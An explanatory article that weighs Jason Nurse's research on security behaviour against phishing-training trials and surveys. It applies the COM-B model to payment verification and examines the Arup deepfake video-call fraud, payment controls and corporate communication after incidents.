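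Security teams may also misjudge what training their colleagues want. At Infosecurity Europe in 2025, Nurse asked an audience of security professionals which training method they preferred, and they overwhelmingly chose games. He then showed them a survey in which only 11% of users chose games, and video and written material were the most popular. But he also asked whether users are right about what works for them, which a survey of preferences can't show.

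### COM-B and a payment request

Nurse recommends that organisations use COM-B, a model from research on health behaviour, to work out why people don't follow security rules. In this model, a behaviour (B) happens when a person has the capability (C), opportunity (O) and motivation (M) for it. As Nurse explained to Dallaway, people must feel able to carry out the behaviour, their environment must let them, and they must want to do it more than they want to do something else.

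The model can be applied to an example that is not Nurse's, in which an accounts clerk receives an urgent email from the finance director asking her to pay £40,000 to a new supplier today. Her employer wants her to check the request through a separate channel before paying, by ringing the director on a number from the staff directory.

- **Capability:** She has to know that a new payee calls for a check, and where to find the number. She does not have to recognise a fake, which few people can do reliably.
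- **Opportunity:** She needs time to make the call, an up-to-date directory and a director who answers the phone.
- **Motivation:** She has to want to check more than she wants to clear the payment and avoid annoying her boss.

If clerks keep skipping the call, the employer can ask which of these is missing. A training course can teach the rule, but it can't give anyone more time or make an irritable director easier to ring. Lack of motivation may well be the main obstacle, because the scammer poses as someone the clerk doesn't like to question. The real director could do more than a trainer to fix that by telling staff to ring every time and thanking them when they do.

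Nurse's phrase "feel able" needs some care when applied to deepfakes. A clerk may feel able to verify her director's identity by voice and be wrong, so capability has to mean that she can actually do the check.

### Trials of training and reminders

The best test of Nurse's low opinion of training is a study at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed simulated phishing emails that the organisation sent to 19,789 employees over eight months in 2023. The organisation had randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. In four groups, employees who clicked on a link in a simulated email immediately saw training material. This was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and either general or about that email. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an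 error page.

Training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%. The average difference was 1.7 percentage points, or about 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 emails. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake Outlook password message, but 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on later emails, although they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues also found that employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

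These results support Nurse's view that training plays only a small part. But they come from one employer and measure clicks on links. Teaching a clerk one fixed procedure for payments might work better than teaching her to spot suspicious emails, but the trial did not test that.

Nurse's case for nudges has some support from a field experiment with 4,554 employees at one company. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) describe sending them three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Some employees who fell for one received training material, while others received only a warning of consequences if they failed again. The warning worked at least as well as the training, so the researchers concluded that the benefit came from reminding people of the threat. In interviews, even the most easily fooled employees said the training had told them nothing new or useful.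 The researchers think phishing succeeds mainly because people aren't paying attention, and less because they lack knowledge.

The experiment fits less well with other parts of Nurse's advice. The reminder that worked was a threat, although he wants employers to avoid using fear. He also told Dallaway that incentives can be an excellent way to encourage individual responsibility, but Lain and colleagues found no benefit from rewarding employees who reported phishing. The reminder also came after a mistake, whereas a prompt that appears just as a clerk enters new bank details would be closer to what Nurse recommends. The experiment provides little evidence of how well such a prompt would work.

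### The "Oh, Behave!" survey

Nurse is a co-author of "Oh, Behave!", an annual survey by CybSafe and the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit. The latest edition, *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2026-2027* (lead author Dobrontei, 2026), came out in October 2026 and covers 5,000 adults in the United States, Britain, India, Brazil and Singapore. It reports that 21% know how to use multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) but never started or have stopped, and that 21% know how to create strong passwords but don't. COM-B would predict this, since knowledge is only one of the things a behaviour requires.

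The headline AI findings in the National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Oh Behave! The 2026 Cybersecurity Attitudes And Behaviors Report* (2026) are about people's own use of AI. For example, 56% of AI users have had no training on AI's security or privacy risks. The previous edition, CybSafe's *The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2025-2026* (2025), is more useful for opinion on AI scams. In that survey, 65% of participants thought AI would make it easier for criminals to impersonate others. This measures worry and doesn't show how many people had encountered such a scam.

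The 2026 survey also seems to contradict the hospital trial. Of the people who had received training, 88% found it useful and 54% said they had got better at spotting phishing. The National Cybersecurity Alliance concludes that training works but too few people get it. However, people can feel more alert after a course and still click on a phishing email. Ho and colleagues measured what employees did when a fake email arrived, so their result is the better guide to whether training works.

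### CybSafe's interest in the advice

Nurse's criticism of training suits CybSafe, which sells an alternative and still listed him as its Director of Science and Research in October 2026. The company makes the same criticism in its marketing. Its *Rebooting risk* opens by saying that training "isn't cutting it" and offers the company's blueprint for human risk management.

Readers can check the criticism of training without relying on CybSafe. Researchers at American universities and ETH Zurich ran the two trials, and in both they found that training material did little. But neither trial tested human risk management, so they don't show that employers who buy it will lose less money to scams.

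Nurse's own research doesn't show that either. For *From Security Awareness and Training to Human Risk Management in Cybersecurity*, a paper for a June 2025 conference, Nurse, Milward and Alashe (2024) interviewed 20 security chiefs and other practitioners about what "human risk management" means. Some saw it as a new name for awareness training, others as a new approach that takes in people, data and whole systems. The three researchers say the subject is under-researched and propose their own vision for it. Oz Alashe is the founder and chief executive of CybSafe.

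Nurse's hopes are clearer in the outline of his IMPACT talk on the study, which describes automated prompts that reach employees just when they need them. The outline also warns that the approach can demand a lot of resources and complex data. The analyst firm Forrester is more confident, and its *Human Risk Management MythBusters* calls it a myth that human risk management is only renamed training. Even if Forrester is right that the products are new, they may not be effective. The interviews can show what practitioners think they are buying, but finding out whether it works would take a trial like the one in San Diego.

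### The Arup fraud

In January 2024, scammers used a fake video meeting to steal about $25.6 million from the engineering firm Arup. They began by emailing three finance employees, according to Corvus Insurance. One of them, who worked in Hong Kong, suspected phishing, according to security advice from UCSF, a Californian university. He then joined a video call with deepfakes that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The call convinced him, and he sent the money to five bank accounts.

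The law firm Mishcon de Reya says the employee was invited to the meeting, while SecurityBrief UK says he requested it himself before he would pay. If he did, he was trying to verify the request, but he was checking with the scammers. Either way, he had the suspicion that awareness training tries to create, but a convincing call removed it.

If the Arup employee had hung up and called the real chief financial officer on a number from the company's own records, he would have learned that there was no such request, which would probably have stopped the fraud. But common advice is to make this check only when in doubt. UCSF recommends calling back if a call seems suspicious. ACCA's *Cyber security AI deep fakes*, guidance from a professional body for accountants, recommends using known contact details if there are any doubts. The employee had no doubts left by the end of the meeting, so a call-back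 rule has to cover every large or unusual payment, including those that seem genuine. An article by the company CyberDexterity on ITWeb likewise recommends moving verification "from optional to automatic".

The same article suggests asking which actions one person can set off alone. A second approver might have stopped the payments if they had checked separately. Someone who had joined the same call, or trusted the first employee's account of it, could have approved them too. The scammers had emailed three people in the finance team, so they may have been ready to deceive more than one.

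A payment delay would have exposed the fakes only if someone had used the time to check, for example after the payment system automatically notified the real chief financial officer. IT Pro's *Preventing deepfake attacks* advises finance staff to refuse to pay under significant time pressure and always compare payment details with a legitimate record. Hang Seng Bank's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Fraud* advises companies to maintain ordinary fraud controls like these because many still work against deepfakes. The bank also recommends taking payment instructions only through approved company channels where possible, since fraudsters usually can't get into them.

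Others recommend call-backs, second approvers and payment delays, but Nurse recommends none of these payment controls in his printed interviews about workplaces. His closest advice is for online daters, whom he tells to slow down and consult a friend or relative.

A company that adopts the controls can still use his views on design. If a second approval takes three days, staff will be tempted to share logins or approve payments without reading them. A short call to a number already displayed in the payment system is less of a burden. The company can also limit the strictest checks to new payees and large sums, so they don't delay every routine invoice.

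The research firm Gartner surveyed 297 senior security leaders between March and May 2026. Gibson (2026) reports in *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise* that 41% had recorded at least one incident involving a deepfake in an employee's audio call during the previous 12 months, and 36% had recorded one in a video call. Older methods were more common, and Kobie (2026) reports in *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* that 79% had seen phishing or related fraud by email.

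The figures don't support the "rise" in Gibson's headline. A year earlier, 43% of 302 leaders reported an audio incident and 37% a video one, according to Gartner's *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025). With samples of this size, a fall of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The surveys count companies with at least one incident, so they would miss an increase in calls per company. The incidents they count may not have led to a payment.

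### What to tell people after a deepfake fraud

Poireault (2026) reports in *CISOs Must Update Incident Response Playbooks for Multimodal Deepfakes* that Gartner has also urged security chiefs to update their incident response plans for deepfakes. Nurse's research covers one part of such a plan, what a company should tell people after an incident. In *A Framework for Effective Corporate Communication after Cyber Security Incidents*, Knight and Nurse (2020) drew on 45 academic articles and expert commentary on British data breaches to build a framework, which they revised after interviewing 13 senior practitioners.

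In the first part of the framework, a company prepares for a breach by deciding what it wants to achieve afterwards, agreeing plans with its partners and rehearsing them. The second part helps managers decide whether to disclose an incident, what to disclose, when and how. Knight and Nurse advise companies to accept responsibility, apologise, use plain language and avoid playing down the harm. They also warn against blaming others. When Ticketmaster blamed a supplier for a breach, the supplier publicly gave a different and plausible account.

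The framework has had some practical influence. Nurse lists a 2023 university news story about how Kent research inspired a communications toolkit for universities. The evidence for the framework is mostly expert opinion. The interviewees liked it, but nobody tested whether companies that followed it kept more of their customers' trust.

Knight and Nurse designed their framework for malicious data breaches, so a company would have to adapt it after a deepfake fraud. In a breach, customers may be at risk because the company lost their data. In a payment fraud like Arup's, the company has lost its own money and customers may have lost nothing, so it may have less reason to apologise publicly and a more urgent need to contact its bank and the police while the money might still be recoverable. It should also find out whether the scammers obtained any personal data, because that could create a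 duty to notify the people affected.

The advice about blame also applies well to deepfake fraud. A company that calls the employee who paid careless brings back the idea of the "weakest link", and one that calls the scammers' AI too sophisticated for anyone to resist avoids explaining why a video call was enough to release $25 million. Most of Knight and Nurse's interviewees firmly opposed companies presenting themselves as victims. That advice is harder to apply here because a defrauded company is a victim, but it can admit that its payment checks failed without denying that it was defrauded.

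Staff also need to hear about a deepfake fraud quickly, because the scammers may try the same approach on someone else in the finance team. One interviewee told Knight and Nurse that companies often forget to brief their own employees. The briefing should explain which request was false and how to verify the next one. The interviewees generally favoured having the chief executive lead communication in a serious crisis, but a video message would be an awkward choice just after scammers had faked a senior colleague on video. A notice on the company's internal site would be easier to trust, because staff can open it for themselves.
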